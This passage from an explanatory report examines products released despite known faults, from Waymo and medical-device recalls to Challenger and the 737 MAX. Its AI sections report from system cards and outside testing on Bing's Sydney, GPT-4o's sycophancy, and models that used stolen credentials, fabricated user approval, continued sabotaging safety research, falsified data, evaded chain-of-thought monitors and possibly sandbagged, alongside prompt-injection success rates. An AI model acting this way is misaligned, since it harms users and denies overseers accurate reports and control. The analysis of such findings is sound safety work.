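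At least one of the later violations involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The human backup failed, as it had in the Uber crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which supports Waymo's argument that human drivers often break this rule too.

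In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the fix was much longer, so the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. For example, if there were 10 incidents a month for two months before the fix and three a month for eight school months after it, 24 of the 44 would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But from January at the latest, Waymo was operating cars that it knew could still pass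 a stopped school bus.

Waymo has since recalled its cars for other weaknesses. In May 2026 it reported that they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). All the affected cars had by then received an "interim remedy", which suggests that Waymo kept them in service before it had a permanent one. That November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A developer may have few examples of such rare situations until its cars meet them on the road.

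### Medical devices that use AI

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorized by the FDA. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by a delay or loss of function.

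The share of AI-enabled devices recalled is much lower than the 35% of newly approved high-risk devices that had serious recalls, but the two groups are hard to compare. Many AI-enabled devices are programs that help doctors read scans, and few keep patients alive. Some of the recalls may also have been unrelated to the machine-learning component.

The early timing suggests that many faults were present at release, but it doesn't show that the makers had found them. Recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation (testing on patients or their data).

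### How engineers decide that a model is good enough

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. The engineers, who worked on products such as chatbots, financial software and autonomous vehicles, released models with known errors. They typically gave a new model to a small share of users first and expanded its use if it performed well. They wrote simple rules to catch bad outputs that they could not eliminate through training, and kept an older model ready in case the new one failed.

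This approach limits the harm from errors that show up quickly. It works less well for rare, serious errors, which may never occur in a small trial. A new model can also perform better on average than the old one but fail in a situation the old one handled, much as Waymo's August release did with school buses.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 about products that worked worse for some groups of people. Teams often learned of such problems from customer complaints, and some worried that fixing one problem would cause another. The interviews and survey explain the practice of releasing models with known serious errors, but they did not measure how often teams did so.

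### What model documentation leaves out

Many developers publish a model card, a document that describes a model and is supposed to state its limitations. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Of these models, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contained only general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any failure the developers had observed.

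Such a disclaimer shows that the developer knew of a general hazard, which is the weakest degree of knowledge. It doesn't specify which requests cause the failure or how often. The card would look the same whether the developer tested the model thoroughly and kept the results private or never tested it.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found a similar pattern in 100 model cards. More than 90% covered technical matters such as architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

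Mamirov and colleagues separately used three language models, deciding by majority vote, to score the public documentation of 50 models. Deception, hallucination and child safety were each worth four points per model, or 200 across all 50. The documentation lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucination and 116 on child safety. The scoring relied on an automated search, so it may have missed some disclosures. The large AI companies scored well above most other developers, and their system cards are a much better source on what they knew.

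Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how fully its developer documented it in its model card. Documentation varied more by company. Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. The researchers counted words, so their results can't show whether the extra text was informative.

Poor documentation also hides where a weakness came from. Developers often train a model partly on another model's outputs, and the new model may pick up the older one's faults. Chae and colleagues note that cards rarely disclose this influence in a standard way. Medical devices modeled on recalled ones pose a similar problem, but a device maker has to tell the regulator which earlier device its own is modeled on. A company that builds a product on a downloaded model may therefore release a fault that the original developer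 had documented, without either company's public record showing it.

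## Which AI models were released with alignment problems already found?

The best-documented cases are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. At release, each developer listed the alignment problems it had found and gave its reasons for going ahead. Microsoft's Bing chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-4o update are earlier, less clear cases. The known warnings before their release were a user's complaint about the Bing chatbot and some testers' vague unease about the GPT-4o update.

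### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Within days, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him.

Microsoft had used the name Sydney for a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a user there posted some of the feature's replies on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. When the user threatened to report the feature for being rude, it answered that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resemble those Roose and others received three months later.

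A forum post doesn't prove that anyone responsible for the launch had read it. But The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to stop such responses. The new Bing was then less than a month old, so this work must have begun before the launch. Microsoft's staff seem to have known of the problem and tried to fix it, with only partial success. It is not public how serious they thought the problem was. Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", though the test in India had apparently already revealed them.

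After the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations because long ones could confuse the model and lead to a tone the company did not intend. The chatbot also began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings. These measures made the behavior harder to trigger but may not have fixed its cause.

### GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This counts as an alignment problem because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage such behavior.

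OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophancy arose. During training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

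Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and had experienced staff chat with the model. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product.

The automated results for the GPT-4o update were generally good, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

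OpenAI chose the favorable measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it has since called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), commenting on the review, also thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and its A/B tests used the same kind of rating as one measure of success. A model that had learned to flatter people would get good ratings in both training and testing, so users' approval in the A/B tests was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

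By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update may have reached many of them even in a few days. The withdrawal was still much faster than the car and device recalls described earlier. OpenAI controlled the software and had a working older version ready.

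The testers' unease barely counts as knowledge of a failure mode, because nobody had identified the fault or measured how often it occurred. OpenAI's review, written in hindsight, may make their remarks seem clearer than they were at the time. The company also had a reason to call the warnings subjective, since a clear warning would have made the launch harder to defend.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with deception or personality, even if it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates before release.

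### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks or redirects risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those blocks and went only to a small number of vetted partners.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. In one test, a security rule blocked a tool that the model needed to submit code. The model found another employee's access token, noted in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. During internal use, it once invented a message in which a user approved a change to an experiment, and then made the change. Anthropic's monitoring found fabrications relevant to security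 in less than 0.01% of the responses it checked, and attempts to get around restrictions were about as rare.

Because such actions are rare, Anthropic also tried to provoke them. It collected internal coding sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had different models continue it for up to eight actions in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable earlier model, but more often than Opus 4.8, the most capable earlier model available to the public. Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to have wider effects than those of either earlier model, such as changing a shared database instead of one person's code. Anthropic flagged destructive behavior in only 1–2% of sessions.

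Analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that it sometimes represented an action as a violation while carrying it out, so clearer rules alone may not prevent this behavior.

Andon Labs, an outside tester, found related problems when it had Fable 5 run a simulated vending machine business against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices, though its reasoning described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

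The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 transcripts in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage more often than earlier models did. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had supplied the initial misbehavior. AISI considered the increase noteworthy because a model that starts misbehaving in real use might also continue. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. That figure probably comes from this test, in which case it measures how often the model continued sabotage, not how often it would start.

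Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned actions to be "low" in the system card's summary but "very low" in the detailed assessment, which added that the risk was higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. This is a fair description of the average across a wide range of tests, but it omits the finding that Mythos 5 was more destructive than Opus 4.8 in coding work.

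Anthropic justified its judgment by saying that the misconduct nearly always served the user's task, that monitoring had found no long-term strategic deception, and that Mythos 5 seemed to add little risk beyond that of Mythos Preview. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a reasonable way to detect new dangers, but it depends on the predecessor having been safe enough. Clearing medical devices based on older ones has the same limitation.

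The system card describes no specific fix for the destructive behavior, though early users of previous versions had complained more about the model breaking explicit rules. Another problem appeared in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Mythos 5 was more likely than Mythos Preview to suggest substitute behaviors whose value clinicians dispute and to apply a diagnosis the user had not mentioned. Anthropic did update the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service, to discourage these responses.

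| Model | Long conversations handled appropriately, without a system prompt | The same on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | Not available there |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5 may be no worse than its predecessors, because the margins of error are wide. The difference between 58% and 96% is much too large to be chance, so the system prompt helped. But it protects only people who use Anthropic's own service. Other companies can build products on Fable 5 through a programming interface (API), and Anthropic could only encourage them to add similar instructions. That is close to a written warning, the weakest safeguard in the FDA's ranking. The model also sometimes endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping. The new instructions had less effect on this behavior,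 and Anthropic said it would consider training future models to address it.

Anthropic had a fix for one security weakness in Mythos 5 but had not yet fully deployed it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an AI agent will follow them. When Mythos 5 operated a web browser with Anthropic's existing safeguards, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Updated safeguards stopped every attack in the test, but Anthropic said in the system card only that it was "planning to deploy" them.

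Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic knowingly accepted trade-offs. It gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it to check whether the draft account of the new model's alignment was fair. Mythos Preview's review described the draft as accurate, but said staff had foreseen some of the regressions as likely side effects of improving the model in other ways. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, if slightly too positive. An AI model's summary is weaker evidence than the discussions themselves, which are not public.

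Soon after the release, Anthropic temporarily shut down both models because of a US government order citing national security. Their first weeks on the market are therefore a poor guide to how much harm these problems would have caused.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, weeks after some of the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The alignment results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compare Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models, so they don't show whether it is more aligned than other companies' models. They show that Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most tests, but was harder to monitor and mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

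The largest test simulated how Astra would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI. Researchers took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding tool, and had both models continue from the same point in each. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses, and an automated monitor then rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan, and neither model received that rating.

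| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above in 54,218 coding tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Coding tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tried to get around a warning in simulated office work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service, planted as a trap, during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Misaligned outcomes in difficult office tasks, under the usual rules for asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
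| Reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in the coding simulation | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The fall from 73 flags to 34 is probably not due to chance. If the flags were independent, random variation in the difference would be about √(73 + 34) ≈ 10, and the actual difference is 39. The remaining 34 flags amount to about one in every 1,600 tasks, so a million similar tasks would produce more than 600 serious flags. But OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

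Some flagged actions were serious. When a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it took a secret access key from a running service and used the key to read workplace messages. In another case, Astra added an exception to a safeguard that allowed only approved code to go into live use. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and keys.

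OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The company found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about misbehavior than Sol's, and that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI called the decline in monitorability "substantial" and wrote that further declines could soon greatly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehavior.

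OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, gives the main reasons for the release. The most worrying monitoring results came mostly from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade detection, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions in the alignment tests. In the system card, OpenAI says it relies mainly on a model's underlying alignment to prevent harm and treats monitoring as additional protection.

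The alignment results depend partly on monitoring, which weakens this argument. In the coding simulation, OpenAI identified misbehavior by examining the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, the monitor may miss misbehavior it would have caught in Sol, and the 53% fall in serious flags would overstate the improvement. The distortion is probably limited, because actions such as deleting data or attacking the planted service are visible without the reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that saw only the models' actions detected more about Astra's behavior than about Sol's.

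Astra's good results are also less reliable because it is more aware of being tested. OpenAI repeated its comparison without the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this excludes only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, evaluated a nearly finished version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned possibly being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

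AISI's tests found more misbehavior than most of OpenAI's own. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by submitting malicious code to an open-source project under a false identity. After AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so the test can't show that it would attack real projects. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research without prompting.

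OpenAI added safeguards instead of delaying the release until it had restored monitorability. It extended automated monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use in which Astra operates tools, and it initially limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The extra monitoring should catch some misbehavior, but Astra is better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

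Transformer, a publication about AI, called Astra's launch irresponsible. It argued that OpenAI was advertising the model's alignment while knowing that the most important evidence for it was questionable. It also quoted two worried OpenAI researchers. Tomek Korbak described the ability to monitor reasoning as a core part of the company's safety strategy and said it had "no good substitute now". Marcus Williams was very worried that Astra was deliberately doing poorly on safety tasks.

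Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, was discouraged by the fall in misbehavior from high rates to almost zero. He thought it suggested that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviors without removing their cause. OpenAI says it designed no training tasks to match the planted-service test and created several other tests after training had ended. That makes narrow training for those tests unlikely. However, OpenAI did penalize cheating more generally during training, and Astra's attacks in the AISI exercises suggest that the effect did not extend to every situation.

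The evidence suggests that Astra was safer than Sol for ordinary tasks but that OpenAI had become less able to check whether this would continue. Since Sol was already available, people who switched to Astra may have faced fewer mishaps. That is a reasonable argument for the release, but it doesn't answer the critics' concern that tests might miss rarer and more serious misbehavior. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring decline further than a certain limit, but Transformer pointed out that the company had not made the limit clear.

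Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasize that observing no failures in its tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere. By the end of September, it had built Astra into always-on agents called "dots".

### Why candid developers look worse

Almost all the evidence against Fable 5 and Astra comes from documents their own developers published. Transformer based most of its criticism on OpenAI's system card and credited the company with sharing many unflattering results. If OpenAI had tested or published less, critics would have had much less evidence, even though the model would have been just as risky.

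OpenAI's own record is another example of disclosure making candid developers look worse than silent ones. In 2025, it published system cards for big launches but treated the April update to GPT-4o as minor. It did not announce the update in advance, and it later admitted that the release notes had contained too little information about the changes. A count of the alignment problems disclosed at release would have included none for this update and a long list for Astra, yet OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days. The public learned of the testers' unease only because the problem became obvious to users and OpenAI then published a review.

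The paradox gives developers a reason to test or report less. It would be fairer to check which tests each developer ran and published before comparing their results. Even then, companies whose tests differ would be hard to compare, so results from outside testers who give several models the same test are especially useful.

Developers can also publish a problem in a way that makes it easy to miss. Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with other models and about test material that had leaked into training data. But it found that Anthropic had reported the safety regressions in Mythos 5 "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considered them a problem across the industry. Customers could read in the announcement for Fable 5 that misaligned behavior was low, but they had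 to search a system card of more than 300 pages to learn where the model had become worse.

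## Why do organizations release products despite known problems?

Releasing a product with known faults is sometimes the right decision. Such a product can do more good than no product, and a firm that waited to fix everything would never release anything complex. But firms also release products when they shouldn't, because a firm bears most of the losses from a delay and often only part of the harm from an accident. In the best-documented disasters, managers also seem to have misjudged the danger more often than they weighed and accepted it.

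### When release is the right choice

Delaying a release can also harm people. In a hypothetical case, a city's new dispatch program gets ambulances to patients faster and saves ten lives a month, but a known fault occasionally sends an ambulance to the wrong address and causes one death a month. If the fix takes two months, waiting for it would prevent two deaths but allow 20 others, so the city should install the program now and fix it later.

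The answer changes if the city has a better alternative. If dispatchers can avoid the fault by reading each address back to the caller, the city should make them do so. If the old program already saves nine of the ten lives, the new one saves only one more a month, and the fault cancels that gain. By the same reasoning, Guidant could not justify selling its old defibrillators once it had corrected ones to sell. Who is at risk also matters. A patient may accept a dangerous device for its benefits, but the woman killed by Uber's test car had not accepted any such risk.

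### The firm's own calculation

Releasing a faulty product can cost a firm less than it costs society. Suppose that fixing a fault would delay a product and cost the firm $20 million, while releasing the product now would carry a 2% chance that the fault causes $2 billion in harm. The firm would bear 30% of the harm through lawsuits, fines and lost sales, and other people would bear the rest. The expected harm is $40 million, but the firm's share is only $12 million, which is less than the cost of the fix.

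| | Calculation | Expected loss from release |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | 2% × 30% × $2 billion | $12 million |
| Society | 2% × $2 billion | $40 million |

The firm saves $20 million by releasing and expects to lose $12 million, so it releases. In general, a firm that cares only about its own costs will release when D > s × p × H, where D is its cost of delay, s is the share of the harm it bears, p is the probability of harm, and H is the amount of harm in dollars.

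In this example, the firm would wait only if the probability of harm were above 3.3%. If the $20 million were also the whole cost of delay to society, waiting would be better for society at any probability above 1%. Between those two figures, a firm that calculates perfectly still releases the product when waiting would be better for society. At a 2% risk, the firm would wait only if it bore more than 50% of the harm. A small firm's share may be far lower than 30%, because a company worth $200 million can't pay for more than a tenth of a $2 billion disaster.

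Delay may cost society more or less than it costs the firm. Customers also lose something by waiting, and if they would lose more than $20 million, release is right for society too. But some of the firm's lost sales may go to a competitor, which costs society little.

The formula also assumes that managers know the probability. If they estimate 2% and the true probability is 10%, the firm's expected loss is $60 million, and the release is a mistake even if the firm considers only its own interests.

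### Selling first and fixing later

Software companies can also release a product and repair it afterwards. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) built an economic model of this choice in *Sell First, Fix Later*. In the model, a firm decides when to release a program and how much to invest in patches, the updates that correct faults in copies already sold. A later release has fewer bugs. Writing a patch costs a fixed amount, and sending it to one more customer costs practically nothing.

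A larger market favors early release when a patch costs the same regardless of how many customers use the product. Suppose a firm can delay release for a month to remove a bug, losing $1 of profit per customer, or release now and patch the bug later for $1 million in total. With 100,000 customers, the delay costs $100,000, so the firm should fix the bug first. With ten million customers, the delay costs $10 million, so it should release and patch. Market size doesn't change the decision for a car maker, because its repair costs rise with the number of cars sold. If a delay loses it $50 per car and a later repair costs $100 per car, it should fix the fault first whether it sells a thousand cars or a million.

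In Arora and colleagues' model, patching and early release also reinforce each other, since a firm that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner. When they added a second firm, the firm whose product customers valued more released earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but better support later.

The journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, published in 2006, finds that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This seems to contradict the $20 million example. A plausible reason for the later release is that customers gain from having the program early, but the monopolist can't charge them for all of that gain. In the model, bugs also reduce the firm's sales, so it can't ignore them. In the $20 million example, most of the harm falls on people whose losses the firm doesn't bear. Whether firms release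 too early or too late therefore depends largely on who suffers when the product fails.

Later models add that customers help find bugs. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, assume that people find new bugs at a rate of λ × (B − D), where B is the number of bugs in the program, D the number already found, and λ the rate at which people find each remaining one. Before release, λ depends on the firm's testers. Afterwards, it grows with the number of users who send error reports, and can far exceed what any test team could achieve. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. Yet August and Niculescu found that better error reporting can sometimes make it worth waiting longer to release.

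Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, examine bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who privately report security flaws. In their model, honest and malicious hackers race to find each severe flaw, and a bounty makes an honest hacker more likely to find it first. This lowers the expected cost of releasing a flawed product, so the company releases it earlier. Gal-Or and colleagues warn that real companies benefit only if they can check the reports and install fixes safely, and they see bounties as a supplement to testing before release, not a replacement. They also describe research by Jiang and others which found that a company that keeps testing after an early release can end up with fewer failures over the product's lifetime, even though the product starts with more bugs.

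### Where the model fails

The model works best for faults like a word processor crash, where the customer loses an hour's work and the company fixes the problem with a patch. It fails when the harm can't be undone. A patch protects people only once they install it, and does nothing for someone whom the fault has already killed or whose medical records a thief has already copied. For such faults, the firm has to count all the harm that will occur before the repair, which may be most of the total.

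Even a cheap patch protects users only once it is released and installed. Veracode's scans showed that many known flaws stay open for months. Customers may also be slow to install a patch after it is released. Microsoft patched a critical Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry ransomware exploited it to strike more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

AI developers can fix some problems after release but not others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, so it has the same incentive to release early as other software firms. But a developer can't take back copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded, or reverse what an AI agent has already done, such as deleting a customer's only copy of some data.

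### Do managers really calculate?

Economic models treat a release as a calculated decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), questions whether managers make such calculations. She calls the usual picture of corporate misconduct the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows that an action is harmful or illegal and goes ahead because the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

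According to Vaughan, researchers had seldom tested the idea that decision-makers carefully weigh costs and benefits, and the tests gave it little support. Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found evidence of such weighing in only two. Most managers interviewed in other studies did not think about penalties in this way. Decision-makers tend to consider a few key figures rather than every possible outcome, and they often follow established routines.

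Two famous cases had made this picture popular. In one, executives of electrical equipment companies admitted they had known their price-fixing was illegal. In the other, the Ford Pinto case, Vaughan says executives weighed lives against the cost of a redesign. The Pinto memo is weak evidence for that, as explained earlier.

Grabosky's result also needs caution because his cases concern government bodies that broke rules, not companies deciding whether to release a product, and because managers who do weigh lives against money have good reason not to write it down. There is also measured evidence that firms respond to costs. Gal-Or and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found software makers issued patches faster once a flaw became public, when ignoring it would hurt them more. However, managers can respond to incentives without calculating. A team that knows its bonus depends on the launch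 date will find reasons to launch, even if nobody estimates the probability and cost of a failure.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Vaughan's alternative explanation comes from her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing the seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. Engineers had known for years that the seals were not working as designed.

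According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, when a shuttle returned with a fault, engineers worked out the cause and tried to fix it. For the O-rings, they added a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes appeared to work, and NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard for judging the next one.

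On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places held a conference call because forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F overnight, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* recounts how a firm "no-go below 53°F" became the much vaguer statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". Geraghty attributes the change to NASA's strong faith in the backup O-ring.

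The clean flight record and the backup seal both justified less confidence than they seemed to. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch. If every flight had carried a 3% chance of disaster, the chance of no disaster in the first 24 would have been about 48% (0.97²⁴), so a clean record could not show that the risk was small. Flights in mild weather also revealed little about the risk on a freezing morning. If seal failures are independent, two seals that each fail 5% of the time will both fail on only one flight in 400. But cold stiffens both seals at once, so the chance that both fail may be nearly as high as the chance that one does.

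Other explanations compete with Vaughan's. The official inquiry and the press concluded that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Social scientists blamed groupthink until Vaughan's book appeared in 1996, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to silence its own doubts and dismiss outsiders. The engineers who objected were outsiders, employed by a contractor, and NASA's staff had become overconfident because the agency had never lost an astronaut in flight.

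The objections on the eve of the launch are a problem for Vaughan's theory, because they show that some of the people who knew most about the seals did not regard the risk as normal. Her theory explains why managers found the warning unconvincing better than it explains why they didn't wait for a warmer day. Schedule pressure is the obvious reason they didn't wait, though the explanations can all be partly true.

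Her study also has the usual weakness of research on a single disaster. Vaughan criticizes earlier work for relying on accounts given after the event, but she too had to reconstruct Challenger's history from records, knowing how it ended. Organizations live with minor deviations all the time and most never suffer a disaster, so one case can show how normalization happens but not how often it leads to harm. If Vaughan is right, though, the threat of punishment will do little to prevent such accidents, because people who believe they are following normal practice don't expect to be punished.

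### The Boeing 737 MAX warning light

Some known faults survive because an organization classified them as unimportant. The 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the plane's nose and the oncoming air, and a cockpit alert was supposed to warn pilots when their readings disagreed. In 2017 Boeing's engineers discovered that the software had linked the alert to an optional display. The alert did not work for the about 80% of operators who had not bought that display, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* (2019).

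Boeing had sold the disagree alert as a standard feature. But it followed its usual review process, concluded that the fault did not affect safety, and took no further action at the time, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019). The company did not tell the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration until after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 (Los Angeles Times, 2019). That December, a Boeing safety board reviewed the fault again and reached the same conclusion. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March. In May 2019, Boeing said it would correct the software before the grounded planes flew again (ASDNews, 2019).

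The missing alert did not cause either crash. In the Lion Air crash, a false reading from one sensor triggered separate software that pushed the plane's nose down. Neither plane had a working alert, but *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017* (Creedy, 2019) points out that it isn't clear one would have saved the 346 people who died. Boeing could argue that pilots had other signs of a faulty sensor and could fly safely without the alert.

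That argument would be stronger if Boeing had told the pilots. Pilots who don't know that an alert is missing may take the lack of a warning as evidence that the sensors agree, and so not look for other signs of a problem. Postponing the repair may have been defensible, but saying nothing about it kept airlines from judging the risk themselves. The original classification of the problem made it easy to say nothing, much as it did at General Motors when engineers decided that a stalling car was not a safety problem.

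### Starliner's two decisions

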